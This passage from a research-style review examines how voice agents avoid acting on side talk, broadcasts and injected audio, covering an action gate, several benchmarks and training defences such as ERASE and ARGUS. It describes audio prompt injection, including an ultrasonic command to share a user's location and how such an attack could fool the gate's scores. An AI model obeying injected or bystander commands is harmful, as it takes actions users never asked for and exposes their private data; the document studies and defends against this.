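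*α* > *κ*/(*G* + *M*).

With *M* = 0.5, the agent should stay silent if *α* is below 0.2. Latif and colleagues recommend a higher limit in practice, because questioning people who are talking to each other is annoying in a way *κ* doesn't capture. The agent can also wait if hearing a little more is likely to improve the decision enough to justify the delay, for example when a user might be about to correct themselves, as in "fifty, sorry, fifteen".

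### An action gate with four choices

In most current agents, the language model both selects and sends tool calls. Latif and colleagues place an action gate between the model and its tools. The model only proposes a call, and the gate determines whether the agent acts, waits, asks or stays silent. A full-duplex model can keep talking in the meantime, because the gate holds back only the tool call.

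The gate receives six numbers between 0 and 1 that describe how likely it is that the speech was for the agent, how well the voice matches the user's, the recogniser's confidence in the words, whether different tools agree on them, whether the sentence is finished, and how risky the action is. It combines them using readable rules based on degrees of "low", "medium" and "high". If the speech probably wasn't for the agent, the gate stays silent. If the sentence isn't finished, it waits. If the action is risky and the words are uncertain, it checks with the user. When two choices are equally well supported, it takes the more cautious one.

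In the paper's example, a user asks for a parcel to be sent to number fifteen while somebody nearby says "fifty". The gate's confidence is 90% that the user is addressing it, 85% in the voice and only 55% in the number. The product is 0.42, so it asks, "fifteen or fifty?" The example also shows that the rules don't always follow the formula. With the same evidence, the rules would let the agent read out the weather, but the formula would make it ask first even if a wrong forecast did no harm, because the threshold would still be 0.7. Most people would probably prefer the rules here.

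### What happened with recorded speech

The team tested the gate with WearVox, a set of recordings from smart glasses that includes 582 recordings of side talk (speech not meant for the assistant) and 500 valid requests. They tuned the gate on 30% of the recordings and tested it on the rest. The agent was Qwen2-Audio, the open model from 2024 that other researchers had attacked with noise.

| How the agent decided | Side talk acted on | Valid requests served | Asked a question |
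|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 41.2% | 88.4% | 0% |
| The model with the best prompt | 19.4% | 84.7% | 0% |
| A check on the recogniser's confidence only | 36.5% | 79.0% | 24.7% |
| Tuned gate, addressedness judged from the transcript | 21.6% | 83.0% | 31.2% |
| Tuned gate, addressedness judged from the sound | 7.9% | 84.6% | 33.4% |
| Tuned gate with a separate detector and several microphones | 4.1% | 86.2% | 29.5% |

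Several versions of the gate cut the share of side talk acted on to between 7% and 10%, while serving 83% to 85% of valid requests. Two other open models improved by similar amounts. Confidence in the transcribed words hardly helped, since people talking to a friend can be perfectly clear. The audio helped a great deal. When the same model had to judge from a transcript whether speech was meant for it, the gate acted on nearly three times as much side talk. This is a problem for cascades that pass on only text.

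How the gate combined the evidence mattered much less. A version with plain cut-offs did about as well as one that used degrees of "low" and "high", so a developer could start with cut-offs and put more work into the evidence.

The gates responded with a question to about a quarter of valid requests and more than a third of side talk, so such an agent would often interrupt a family chatting nearby. If interrupting a bystander is as bad as carrying out a wrong low-risk action, the main version of the gate is no better overall than the best prompt. When the team made it ask less than half as often, it acted on 13.2% of side talk.

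A separate detector is also faster. The gate's own rules took less than a tenth of a millisecond, and the detector took 9 milliseconds. Asking Qwen2-Audio whether the speech was meant for it typically took 142 milliseconds, more than the 100 milliseconds that the team allowed for a response to feel immediate.

WearVox contains no set-up recordings of the users' voices, so the gate treated every speaker as a perfect match. The WearVox results therefore show the value of judging whether a command was meant for the system, but don't measure how well the gate rejects an unauthorised person. A second benchmark, VGBench, tests this by having a different speaker give the same command. There the gate raised the rate of correct silence from 3.1% to 65.8%. Without the voice comparison, the rate was 52.1%, though some of that difference may come from changes in distance and timing. The team tested no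 commercial models.

### What rests on simulation

Latif and colleagues also simulated 200,000 proposed actions, using invented scores instead of sound. A gate that used only the recogniser's confidence led to wrong actions 14.0% of the time. Adding evidence about the speaker and the addressee cut this to 1.4%. Also accounting for risk cut wrong high-risk actions from about 1.4% to 0.05% or less.

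The team chose how the scores behaved, so these results show that the rules work if the assumptions are right. The much smaller improvement with recorded speech is better evidence of what to expect from a product. In the simulation, waiting for a possible correction before risky actions cut errors caused by a user's change of mind from 38.6% to 2.4%, with an average delay of less than half a second. But the team treats a claim as supported only if recordings confirm it, and by that standard the benefit of waiting remains unproved.

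When actions were clearly either high-risk or low-risk, confirming every high-risk one worked slightly better than the more elaborate gates, which is encouraging for companies that already confirm risky actions. But that policy also checked who was speaking and to whom. Without those checks, an agent would still carry out harmless-looking commands that nobody gave it.

### When the probabilities or the answers are wrong

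The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when the agent is 90% sure, it is right about 90% of the time. Suppose it reports 98% for a high-stakes action when the true probability is 90%. It will act, and the average result will be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, whereas a successful question would have scored 0.7.

The team tested this in simulation by inflating the scores, so that 0.5 became about 0.76. When the recogniser was overconfident, gates that ignored risk wrongly took about 7% of high-risk actions, while the tuned or calibrated gates that considered risk wrongly took 0.3% or less. When the addressedness score was inflated, the tuned gate that used degrees of "low" and "high" acted on 4.5% of side talk, up from 0.2%. Gates that combined the same evidence in other ways acted on 7% to 13%. The team's hand-written rules did worst, even with accurate scores,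 so rules that are readable and sound sensible aren't necessarily safe. Nobody has yet measured well how the calibration of audio-language models changes between rooms or microphones.

The formula also assumes that a question always settles the matter. If it succeeds only with probability *q* and the agent otherwise stays silent, asking is worth less, and the threshold drops to

1 − ((1 − *q*)(*G* + *M*) + *κ*)/(*G* + *C*).

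If four in five questions succeed, the threshold for acting falls from 0.85 to 0.70 for the reversible action and from about 0.97 to 0.95 for the costly one. This is reasonable on average but awkward for people who find it hard to answer aloud, because a gate tuned to them would act on weaker evidence. Letting them answer with buttons would raise *q* and avoid the problem.

No real users answered questions in the tests with recorded speech, so the 84.6% in the table assumes that every question about a valid request succeeds. If four in five succeeded, the gate would serve 79.0% of requests, fewer than the best prompt does. If only half succeeded, it would serve around 71%.

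A wrong answer to the gate's question is worse than no answer, because it can lead the gate to act on side talk. The team counted each question about side talk only as an interruption, not as a possible step towards a wrong action. But if a "yes" from the television or an invented "okay" followed one in ten of those questions, the gate would act on roughly 11% or 12% of side talk instead of 7.9%.

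### A hidden command beneath the user's voice

Suppose a user asks for the weather while an attacker plays an ultrasonic command telling the agent to share the user's location. Latif and colleagues say researchers should measure the attack success rate, but they did not test any attacks, so we have to infer the outcome from the design.

The gate could easily get this wrong. The user is talking to the agent, so the addressedness score is high. Most of the speech in the recording is hers, so the speaker match may be high too. If the model picks up the attacker's words clearly, its confidence in the content will also be high. With scores of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.95, *p* is about 0.88, even though the true probability that she wanted to share her location is close to zero.

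The estimate goes wrong because the first two scores describe the user's voice and the third describes the attacker's. Multiplying them makes sense only if all three refer to the words that led to the tool call. The simulation included overlapping speakers, but the overlap lowered the scores and made the gate more cautious, whereas a well-designed attack might leave the scores high.

At 0.88, the formula would let the agent take a low-risk action but require it to ask before a high-risk one. The question "Shall I share your location?" would alert a user who had only asked about the weather. The paper's example rules are less safe here because they let the agent take even a risky action whenever all the evidence is "high". A tuned version might set a stricter standard for "high".

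Separating the voices first would help because the system could then score each track on its own and attach the scores to the tool call that came from it. A second voice that didn't match the user's would get a low speaker score, and the example rules would reject any command from it that wasn't low-risk. This combination is untested, and with CADV alone, about a third of ultrasonic commands succeeded. The combination would also do little against an adversarial perturbation that steers the model without forming a second voice.

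If the gate required a tap on the user's phone instead of a spoken answer, the location would stay private even if every score was wrong. But the gate would not apply if the designers had classed location sharing as low-risk.

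## How is the ability to ignore surrounding sound tested?

A fair test needs both speech the agent should ignore and genuine requests. Otherwise, an agent could pass by never acting or by obeying every voice. Preferably, both kinds of speech should use the same words, so that the agent can't work out the right response from the wording alone.

Let *h* be the share of genuine commands that an agent carries out, and *f* the share of other people's commands that it carries out. A simple score is

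(*h* + 1 − *f*) / 2.

An agent that always obeys (*h* = *f* = 1) and one that always stays silent (*h* = *f* = 0) both score 50%, so a useful agent has to score higher.

### The same command from two people

VGBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, comes closest to this design. For each of its 1,018 items, the model receives a list of tools and must call a tool, answer in words, or output a marker that means "stay silent".

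In 395 side-talk recordings, one person says two sentences in a row, one to the assistant and one to somebody nearby. The model should act only on the sentence meant for it. In 223 self-talk recordings, someone thinks aloud in words that sound like a command, and the model should stay silent. Hired speakers recorded both sets.

The other 400 items use synthetic voices and test how the model responds to a change of speaker. Each has three versions. In the first, one voice sets the scene and gives a command, and the model should call the tool. In the second, the same voice sets the scene, but a different, more distant voice gives the command after a 0.6-second pause, and the model should stay silent. The third gives the same words as text, to check that the model can pick the right tool at all.

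| Model, without special training | Right tool for the user's command | Right tool from text | Silent after a bystander's command | Silent during self-talk | Side talk handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-R1.1 | 96% | 97% | 1% | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| Nemotron-Omni | 84% | 85% | 0% | 28.7% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80% | 71% | 7% | 68.6% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 77% | 81% | 1% | 57.0% | 39.0% |
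| Kimi-Audio-7B | 53% | 44% | 14% | 30.5% | 38.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 36.0% |

Step-Audio understood almost every command and then ignored the change of speaker. Kimi-Audio stayed silent for the most bystander commands, but it also chose the right tool for only about half of the user's own. Averaging the bystander column with the user's-command column gives Step-Audio 48.5% and every other model less, so none of them beat an agent that never acts. (Audio Flamingo's zeros for tools are partly a matter of format, because it writes tool calls in its own notation.)

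The models also made different mistakes with side talk. Qwen3-Omni tended to act on whichever sentence came first, Gemini tended to act on whichever came later, and Step-Audio often responded to both.

The team then tried three ways of improving Qwen3-Omni without retraining it. When the model had to work out who was being addressed before it acted, its side-talk score rose to 46.6%, but it no longer stayed silent for any bystander command. Giving it tools to measure pitch and loudness raised silence during self-talk to 85.7%, but its side-talk score fell to 23.0%, largely because it now stayed silent too often. The self-talk score can therefore be misleading, since no self-talk item calls for action and constant silence would score 100%. With none of the three methods did the model stay silent for more than 6% of bystander commands.

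### Speaker, distance and pause

The bystander version changes the voice, the apparent distance and the pause all at once, so a model that stays silent may have detected a different speaker or only an echo.

This confound doesn't explain the untrained models' failure, since they had three clues and used none of them. When Zhang and colleagues varied the clues separately for 80 of the commands, Qwen3-Omni stayed silent between 0% and 7.5% of the time, whatever the combination. The confound matters much more for a model that passes, since a model that relied on distance alone would obey a guest who leaned over the phone. One model that the team trained on such recordings relied on distance as well as on the speaker.

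The scoring rule also requires the agent to ignore any speech that sounds far away, even a command from the user. This is reasonable for smart glasses, but it would be a bad rule for a kitchen speaker whose owner is at the sink.

VGBench checks only the name of the tool a model calls, so a model that sent money to the wrong person would still get credit. Another language model graded some of the side-talk answers, and VGBench doesn't report how often people agreed with that model's grades.

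### Real recordings from smart glasses

*WearVox* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses real recordings instead. Groups of two or three people loosely followed scripts while one of them wore AI glasses with several microphones. The 3,842 recordings, made in offices, cars and parks and beside construction sites, cover five tasks. An agent that always stayed silent would score about 54% on the side-talk task, because it contains slightly more side talk than valid requests.

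Kimi-Audio scored 47.0%, which is worse than that. Qwen2.5-Omni scored only 60.4%, GPT-4o Audio 66.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 88.2%. Letting Gemini reason before answering raised its score to 91.4% but added almost a second to the wait. These are 2025 models, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

Scores on WearVox look far better than on VGBench, probably because a model can often work out the answer from the words alone. GPT-5 received only a Whisper transcript, with no information about voice or distance, and still scored 73.8%. A transcript would not help at all with VGBench's change-of-speaker items.

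A model trained with two microphone channels scored 93.9% on side talk, while a version of the same model trained with one channel scored 85.4%.

WearVox also includes 106 recordings with background music. Across the benchmark's tasks, GPT-5 with Whisper was right 47.2% of the time with music and 63.0% in a quiet office, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with music than in the quiet office. These figures measure how much music interferes with a request, but not whether an agent would obey a command in the lyrics.

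### Stray speech while the agent is talking

Full-duplex agents must also handle speech that starts while they are answering. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by playing synthetic speech over the agent's own. In some clips the user interrupted the agent, and the agent should respond. In others the user spoke to someone else, or a distant stranger talked about something unrelated, and the agent should continue its answer.

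| System (2024–25) | Responded to a real interruption | Responded when the user spoke to someone else | Responded to background speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78% | 91% | 93% |
| Freeze-Omni | 72% | 58% | 63% |
| Moshi | 50% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 33% | 0% | 70% |
| Nova Sonic | 24% | 10% | 1% |

Amazon's Nova Sonic talked through most real interruptions, so its excellent score in the last column is misleading on its own. GPT-4o Realtime instead responded to nearly everyone. The stray speech was quieter and more muffled than the interruptions, so this test also changes several clues at once.

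An agent can stay silent and still be influenced by what it heard. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) scores silence and influence separately. Its "ignore" task has 400 synthetic clips in which unrelated speech occurs partway through the user's turn. In one, a customer describing a sofa breaks off to say, "Nadia, could you hold my water bottle?" The model must stay silent during the aside, apart from an acknowledgement of up to three words. If it does, GPT-5.4 judges whether the aside influenced its later answer.

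| Model | Silent during the stray speech | Later answer unaffected, if it was silent | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voila-Autonomous | 99.0% | 82.6% | 82% |
| Lychee-FD | 80.8% | 97.5% | 79% |
| Grok Voice | 98.5% | 75.4% | 74% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 93.5% | 73.8% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 79.0% | 81.3% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 68.5% | 79.9% | 55% |

The leaks came mostly from remarks the user made to someone else. After Grok Voice and GPT-Realtime-2.1 had correctly stayed silent during these remarks, about half of their later answers still drew on them. When the speech came from a distant stranger instead, at least 94% of their later answers were unaffected. The models are evidently much better at ignoring a different voice than at detecting when the user is talking to someone else. DuplexAct gives the models no tools, but an agent with tools could later act on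 speech that wasn't meant for it.

Voila's first place should be interpreted with caution. In a separate task that required a reply, only 20% of its timely replies addressed what the user wanted, compared with 79% to 83% for the four commercial models. The published criteria for the "ignore" task also include no penalty for never answering, although the criteria for some other tasks do.

### Conversations with several people

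In a shared conversation, the agent can't simply discard speech meant for others, because it may need the information later. *Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,000 synthetic scenes in which three or four people talk among themselves and to an assistant called Aria. Each scene includes one open request to Aria, along with turns that mention her, address someone else or address nobody. In some scenes, a person also answers a question meant for Aria, and she should then stop talking.

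The team separately scored whether the system began to answer a request, whether its answer was right, whether it stayed silent when it should, and whether it stopped in time. Of the eight open models they tested, MiniCPM-o 4.5 did best on the first three. When the request named Aria, it began an answer 94.8% of the time and stayed silent in 92.7% of the other turns, but only 45.3% of its answers were right. PersonaPlex was speaking after 99% of requests, but it stayed silent in only 4.1% of the turns that called for silence.

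Each scene also has a second version in which the request doesn't name Aria and the listener must infer that it is for her. Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading a transcript labelled with the speakers, responded to 94.7% of the requests that named Aria and 30.4% of those that didn't. For each of the eight speech models, the two rates differed by no more than 1.2 percentage points. The models may have been good at inferring from context who was being addressed, or they may not have been using the name. The second explanation seems more likely for a model such as PersonaPlex, which talks almost constantly.

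DuplexAct and Duplex-MPE also reward slightly different behaviour. DuplexAct penalises any influence of the ignored speech, even as a source of facts, whereas in Duplex-MPE an overheard remark can supply part of the right answer. Duplex-MPE is closer to the rule that overheard words are information. The conflict is small in practice because the stray speech in DuplexAct is unrelated to the user's request.

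### Television, music and noise during a call

Tests with simulated phone calls cover broadcasts better, though they measure the effect on the whole call. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, the sounds that contained words did the harm. Television cut completed calls from 38.7% to 8.6% and café chatter cut them to 27.4%, while agents completed 41.4% with street noise. In the call records, agents answered the broadcast, treated it as the caller or cancelled their own replies. Nine of the 14 systems completed fewer than 5% of calls with the television on. Some of this may be due to set-up, since the team ran one OpenAI model without noise reduction and switched noise reduction off for another system.

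*The Voice on the Line* (2026) adds background music and counts how often the agent stops talking when the caller has said nothing. Filtering out noise can make speech detection less accurate. With babble in the background, one commercial filter increased the share of the caller's pauses that the speech detector classified as speech from 11.8% to 15.4%, because removing noise from babble makes it sound more like a voice. *τ-Voice* (2026) adds bursts of noise and remarks meant for other people to customer-service calls. In one example, the agent responds when the customer tells someone else, "Give me a moment."

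### What developers report

Developers publish much less about this. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety report for the July launch, describes tests of how the models respond to requests for disallowed content. These tests used real recordings, shared with users' consent, and synthetic speech written to cover difficult cases. Testers also tried "audio-specific perturbations", but the card gives no separate results for these. It reports no test of side talk, broadcasts, music or silence. Such tests were less urgent at launch because GPT-Live had little access to tools of its own, but other companies can now connect it to their own tools.

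Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Model Evaluation* (2026) describes two tests of the model, one on long conversations and one on reasoning about recordings. As described, both measure how well the model answers, and neither measures whether it stays silent when it should. In its March model card, Google DeepMind (2026) also reports that the model scored 90.8% on a test of spoken tool use, which was made by turning written requests into speech.

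Google claims that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is better at telling relevant speech from traffic or television, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live gets its ‘biggest upgrade yet’ with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*. In DuplexAct, an outside test, the model spoke during 21% of the stray speech. Its predecessor offered proactive audio, which is meant to limit replies to "queries directed to the device", according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API*. The newer model doesn't support this feature yet, according to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview*. Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledges in an August model card for its translation model that "not all background audio may be ignored".

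### Which sounds the tests cover

In the table, "ignore" means the test checks whether the agent wrongly responds to the sound. "Disturb" means the test checks only whether the sound interferes with another task. A dash means the published descriptions mention no such test.

| Test | Bystanders and side talk | Broadcasts | Music | Noise | Ultrasound | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGBench | Ignore | – | – | – | – | – |
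| WearVox | Ignore | – | Disturb | Disturb | – | – |
| Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 | Ignore | – | – | – | – | – |
| DuplexAct | Ignore | – | – | – | – | Pauses while the user is speaking |
| Duplex-MPE | Ignore | – | – | – | – | – |
| Meyer and colleagues | Disturb | Disturb | – | Disturb | – | – |
| *The Voice on the Line* | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore | – | False starts while the caller is silent |
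| AudioAgentSecurity | Ignore | – | – | Ignore (commands disguised as noise) | Ignore (simulated) | – |
| GPT-Live System Card | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The tests in the table cover side talk well, but hardly any include commands in broadcasts or song lyrics. The entries for *The Voice on the Line* test whether the agent stops or starts talking, not whether it obeys such commands. Only AudioAgentSecurity, the benchmark of deliberate attacks, includes ultrasound. Nothing in the table tests whether an agent treats silence as consent.

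The tests also rarely combine each other's strengths. VGBench gives the agent tools and uses the same words in requests and side talk, but its bystanders are synthetic. WearVox uses real rooms, but its side talk and requests use different words. The three full-duplex tests measure timing but give the agent no tasks. A better test would record real people giving the same command to the agent and to each other, with the agent connected to working tools.

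### What a test of each rule would measure

The six candidate rules for sound could all be tested with ordinary audible recordings, so none of them needs a new attack signal.

| Rule | What to compare | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Only an authorised person addressing the agent has authority | One command from the user to the agent, from the user to a friend, and from a guest, with distance and pauses varied separately | Wrong actions and missed requests, reported separately |
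| Words in played media are information | A request to summarise a recording, and a request to do what the recording says | Tool calls that the user didn't ask for, and summaries that leave something out |
| Sound events inform but don't command | An alarm with and without a standing instruction from the owner | Whether the agent reports the alarm, and whether it acts only when instructed |
| Silence is not consent | A clear "yes", silence, and room noise after the agent asks for confirmation | Actions carried out in each case |
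| Surrounding sound can't confirm a risky action | The user's confirmation, and a "yes" from a television or guest | Actions carried out in each case |
| The agent mentions command-like sounds | Recordings with and without such a sound | Useful mentions, needless ones, and private details revealed |

The count should come from a record of what the tools did, because an agent that says nothing may still have started a task in the background, as *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) points out. Xu and colleagues distinguish between producing a tool call, sending it, and what happened afterwards. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) notes that WearVox does not check what happened after the call was sent. Asking the user cannot replace this record. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, the simulated caller was satisfied with 2,072 calls, but 54.2% of those had failed.

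Tests of risky actions also have to be much larger. An agent with a true error rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of making no mistakes in *n* independent trials. That chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is roughly the highest error rate that a perfect score leaves plausible. A perfect score on the 100 background-speech clips in Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 would still allow an error rate of up to about 3%, and a perfect score on VGBench's 400 bystander commands would allow up to about 0.75%. To show that an agent wrongly carries out fewer than one in 10,000 overheard payment commands, a tester would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake, and more if the trials reused the same few voices and rooms.

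## Can models be trained to ignore instructions in surrounding sound?

Training works much better than a warning in the prompt, at least against audible commands. It raised the rate at which one model stayed silent after a bystander's command from 0% to 91.3%. Two other models stopped following spoken instructions planted in recordings, with no failures in 1,000 test questions each. But these tests used fixed, audible commands, and a defence that stops those can still fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

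### Why a warning isn't enough

The simplest defence is to tell the model to ignore instructions in the surrounding sound. Hong and colleagues, who developed a training method called ERASE, tried this as a baseline on two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They inserted a spoken instruction into each recording and asked the model a typed question about the recording. Without any defence, the smaller model at least partly followed 18.4% of the inserted instructions. Telling it to ignore them raised this to 23.7%, while a general warning about prompt injection lowered it to 10.2%. The effects were reversed on the larger model, which at least partly followed 12.4% with no defence, 5.5% when told to ignore them and 15.2% with the general warning.

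In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) got worse results with Kimi-Audio. Either kind of warning roughly doubled the share of injected instructions the model followed, from 16.6% to more than 34%. The general warning also cut the share of users' questions it answered correctly from 45.6% to 7.5%. The team suspects that a warning draws the model's attention to the instruction it should ignore. A prompt warning also did little against the hidden instructions of AudioHijack, so developers can't assume a warning will help.

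### Training on matched pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on part of their benchmark, VGBench, and called the result VoxGate. The most important training examples were matched pairs in which the user and a bystander give the same command and the model should obey only the user.

A model trained only on bystanders' speech might learn to always stay silent, so the team added side talk, self-talk and ordinary tasks from WearVox, such as answering questions and translating. They trained a small set of extra weights in the language model and left the audio encoder unchanged. The encoder must therefore already have been passing on clues about voice or distance that the language model didn't use before this training.

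| Held-out test | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent after a bystander's command | 0% | 91.3% | 92.5% |
| Right tool for the user's command | 81.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Right tool from text | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Side talk handled correctly | 53.2% | 68.4% | 70.9% |
| Silent during self-talk | 50.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% |

The 91.3% is 73 of 80 commands. VoxGate still selected the right tool for all 80 of the user's own commands, so it had not simply become less likely to act. Supervised training hardly improved the handling of self-talk, probably because the speaker is the user and only the meaning of the words shows that they aren't a request.

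The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards outputs that the model produces itself. Zhang and colleagues put the outputs for both halves of a pair into one group and compared each reward *r* with the group's average:

*A* = (*r* − average) / spread.

A correct action earns +1 and a wrong one −1. Suppose the model produces four outputs for each half and calls the tool all eight times. The four calls in the user's half earn +1 and the four in the bystander's half earn −1, so the average is 0. Training then encourages the call in the user's half and discourages it in the bystander's. If each half had its own group, all four rewards in that group would be equal and the model would learn nothing from them.

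The idea is clever, but the evidence for it is weak. After the second stage, the model correctly handled one more of the 80 bystander commands, about two more side-talk recordings and about four more self-talk recordings. The team ran this stage only once, so the gains could be chance, and didn't compare it with ordinary, unpaired reinforcement learning.

Learning when to stay silent didn't make the model worse at other tasks. Its score on 384 held-out WearVox tasks rose from 45.6% to 72.1% after supervised training. A model trained on WearVox alone scored 63.3%.

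### What VoxGate had learned

The bystander in these pairs had a different voice from the user, was at a different distance, and spoke after a pause. Zhang and colleagues used the same 80 commands to separate the effects of these three clues. The pause alone made almost no difference. When only the voice changed, VoxGate stayed silent 35% of the time, rising to 50% when the new voice also followed a pause. A guest speaking close to the phone would therefore have been obeyed at least half the time.

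The team then trained a second version in which distance and pauses varied independently of who was speaking. They also made a second set of test recordings. Only the command sounded distant in the first set, but in the second, when the command sounded distant, so did everything said before it. The table shows how often each version stayed silent after a command that followed a 0.6-second pause.

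| Who gave the command | VoxGate, first set | Retrained version, first set | VoxGate, second set | Retrained version, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, nearby | 1% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| User, far away | 60% | 90% | 6% | 5% |
| Bystander, nearby | 50% | 83% | 19% | 85% |
| Bystander, far away | 91% | 88% | 46% | 96% |

VoxGate often stayed silent when the user's voice suddenly sounded far away, but hardly ever when it sounded far away throughout. It had probably learned to detect a change in acoustics partway through the recording rather than distance itself. This explanation is tentative because the two cases were tested on different recordings.

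The retrained version was much better at ignoring a nearby bystander, but its tool-use accuracy on WearVox fell from 90.2% to 83.0%. In the second set, it also obeyed the user from far away 95% of the time. This counts as an error under VGBench, which requires models to ignore distant speech, but the owner of a kitchen speaker would want it to respond.

All the voices in these tests were synthetic, so the tests didn't cover natural speech from bystanders. The test commands were new to the model, but the team didn't exclude whole families of tools or phrasings from training. VoxGate shows that a model can learn to make the distinction, but not that it would do so reliably in a real kitchen.

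Researchers have also trained full-duplex models to cope with other voices. Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *IRAF*, add a component that compares the incoming sound with the intended speaker's voice, estimates how reliable the sound is, and scales the signal accordingly before the language model uses it. This improved the replies and the timing when other people were talking. The model in *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) responded to side conversations and background speech less often than the other open systems it was compared with on Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5. Both results concern conversation, so they don't show whether such a model would withhold a tool call.

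### Learning to answer as if the command were silent

ERASE deals with recordings that a user gives to the model. It starts from the idea that a model can already answer properly when a recording contains no attack, so its answers to those recordings can serve as the standard.

Suppose a recording contains footsteps, and an attacker has inserted a voice that tells the model to do something other than answer the user's question. During training, Hong and colleagues know where the voice begins and ends, so they make a second version of the recording, of the same length, with that stretch silenced. A frozen copy of the model receives the user's question and this edited version. The model in training receives the same question and the recording with the voice intact, and starts writing an answer.

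At each step of that answer, both models estimate the probability of every possible next word (strictly, every word or part of a word). If *P* is the frozen model's estimate and *Q* the other's, the training reduces

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(word) × log(*P*(word) / *Q*(word)).

The sum is zero when the two models' estimates match. If the frozen model gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, while the model in training gives the reverse, the sum is about 1.76. Once the model in training gives "yes" 80% and "no" 20%, the sum falls to about 0.04. The penalty is largest when the model in training gives a low probability to a word that the frozen copy, whose input never included the attacker, gives a high one. The model in training writes the answer itself, so training corrects mistakes it actually makes.

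After training, the model handles the full recording by itself. Nobody has to find or silence the injected voice.

Keeping the silent gap helped preserve the model's accuracy on ordinary speech. When the team used the original recording as the standard instead, the model answered slightly more questions correctly under attack (61.0%, against 60.1% for ERASE), but its word error rate on ordinary speech rose to 22.1%, against 8.8% for ERASE and 7.9% for the untrained model. The original recording is shorter than the attacked one, so the model may have learned to ignore stretches of time as well as the command.

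### Blocking the attack but losing the answer

Hong and colleagues compared ERASE with several other defences. One of these, Meta-SecAlign, trains a model to prefer a whole answer that serves the user over one that obeys the attacker. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may answer the user's question and then obey the attacker too, and that a single judgement on the whole answer doesn't show which part was wrong. SecOPD therefore scores each word, much as ERASE does, but considers only the word the model wrote and not all the alternatives. Peng, Lian and colleagues built it for text, and Hong and colleagues applied it to sound.

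ARGUS doesn't retrain the model. Lu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal state, with close to 100% accuracy in most layers, whether it was following the user or the attacker. If *a* is that state, the classifier calculates a score *w*·*a* + *b*, which is positive when the model is following the attacker. When ARGUS detects an injection, it changes the state while the model is writing:

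*a*′ = *a* − *α* × *w*, where *α* = max(0, (*w*·*a* + *b* + *τ*) / ‖*w*‖²).

This lowers the score to −*τ*, a typical value for a model that is following its user. For the first word, ARGUS instead uses a push of fixed strength. If a final check still finds the model following the attacker, ARGUS replaces the answer with a refusal.

In the table, "followed" includes partial compliance with the attacker. Without an attack or a defence, the smaller model answered 60.6% of questions correctly and the larger one 66.6%.

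| Defence | Smaller model: attacks followed | Smaller model: user's question answered correctly | Larger model: attacks followed | Larger model: user's question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 25.9% | 12.4% | 32.3% |
| Loud noise over the recording | 0% | 33.7% | 0% | 39.9% |
| ARGUS | 0.1% | 33.1% | 0.2% | 35.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0% | 54.0% | 0.2% | 61.9% |
| SecOPD | 0% | 58.5% | 0% | 64.2% |
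| ERASE | 0% | 60.1% | 0% | 63.4% |

In the first row, the attack lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 35 percentage points, but the model followed only 18.4% of the injected instructions. The other errors occurred when the voice disrupted the model's answer without getting it to follow the instruction. A defence that only stops the model from following injected instructions would not prevent these errors.

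One test recording contained vehicle sounds and an injected voice telling the model to answer in another language. The undefended model replied in Spanish that there were no vehicles. With the ARGUS and SecOPD defences, the model was also wrong about the vehicles, and it answered correctly only with ERASE. All three defences would have succeeded by the usual measure.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether silencing the injected voice changed the smaller model's most likely next word. It did 67% of the time with no defence, 72% with ARGUS, 8% with Meta-SecAlign and 2% with ERASE. ARGUS had therefore stopped the model from obeying the voice, but the voice still influenced its answers.

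Lu and colleagues report much better answers in their own tests. Under attack, Kimi-Audio with ARGUS followed none of the injected instructions and answered 58.0% of questions correctly, compared with 45.6% without a defence and 65.7% when there was no attack. The developers of ARGUS tune its settings for each model, which may explain part of the difference. Its weak results with Qwen2.5-Omni also come from the developers of a competing method.

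The retrained models kept most of their other abilities, but ARGUS did badly outside the tasks it was built on. Across six tests of reasoning and perception, the undefended smaller model averaged 58.5%. It averaged 57.8% after ERASE training on audio, 57.2% after SecOPD and 59.1% after Meta-SecAlign, but only 12.8% with the audio version of ARGUS. On school mathematics problems, ARGUS reduced accuracy from 74.8% to 3.3%, largely because its final check misclassified harmless answers as obeying an attacker and rejected 96% of them. The ARGUS scores approximate the full defence, since Hong and colleagues applied the check to answers they had generated beforehand.

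Developers could leave the check out. When Lu and colleagues did so in their own test, Kimi-Audio followed 1.0% of attacks instead of none, and its accuracy hardly changed. Omitting the check may be reasonable for an agent with a separate action gate.

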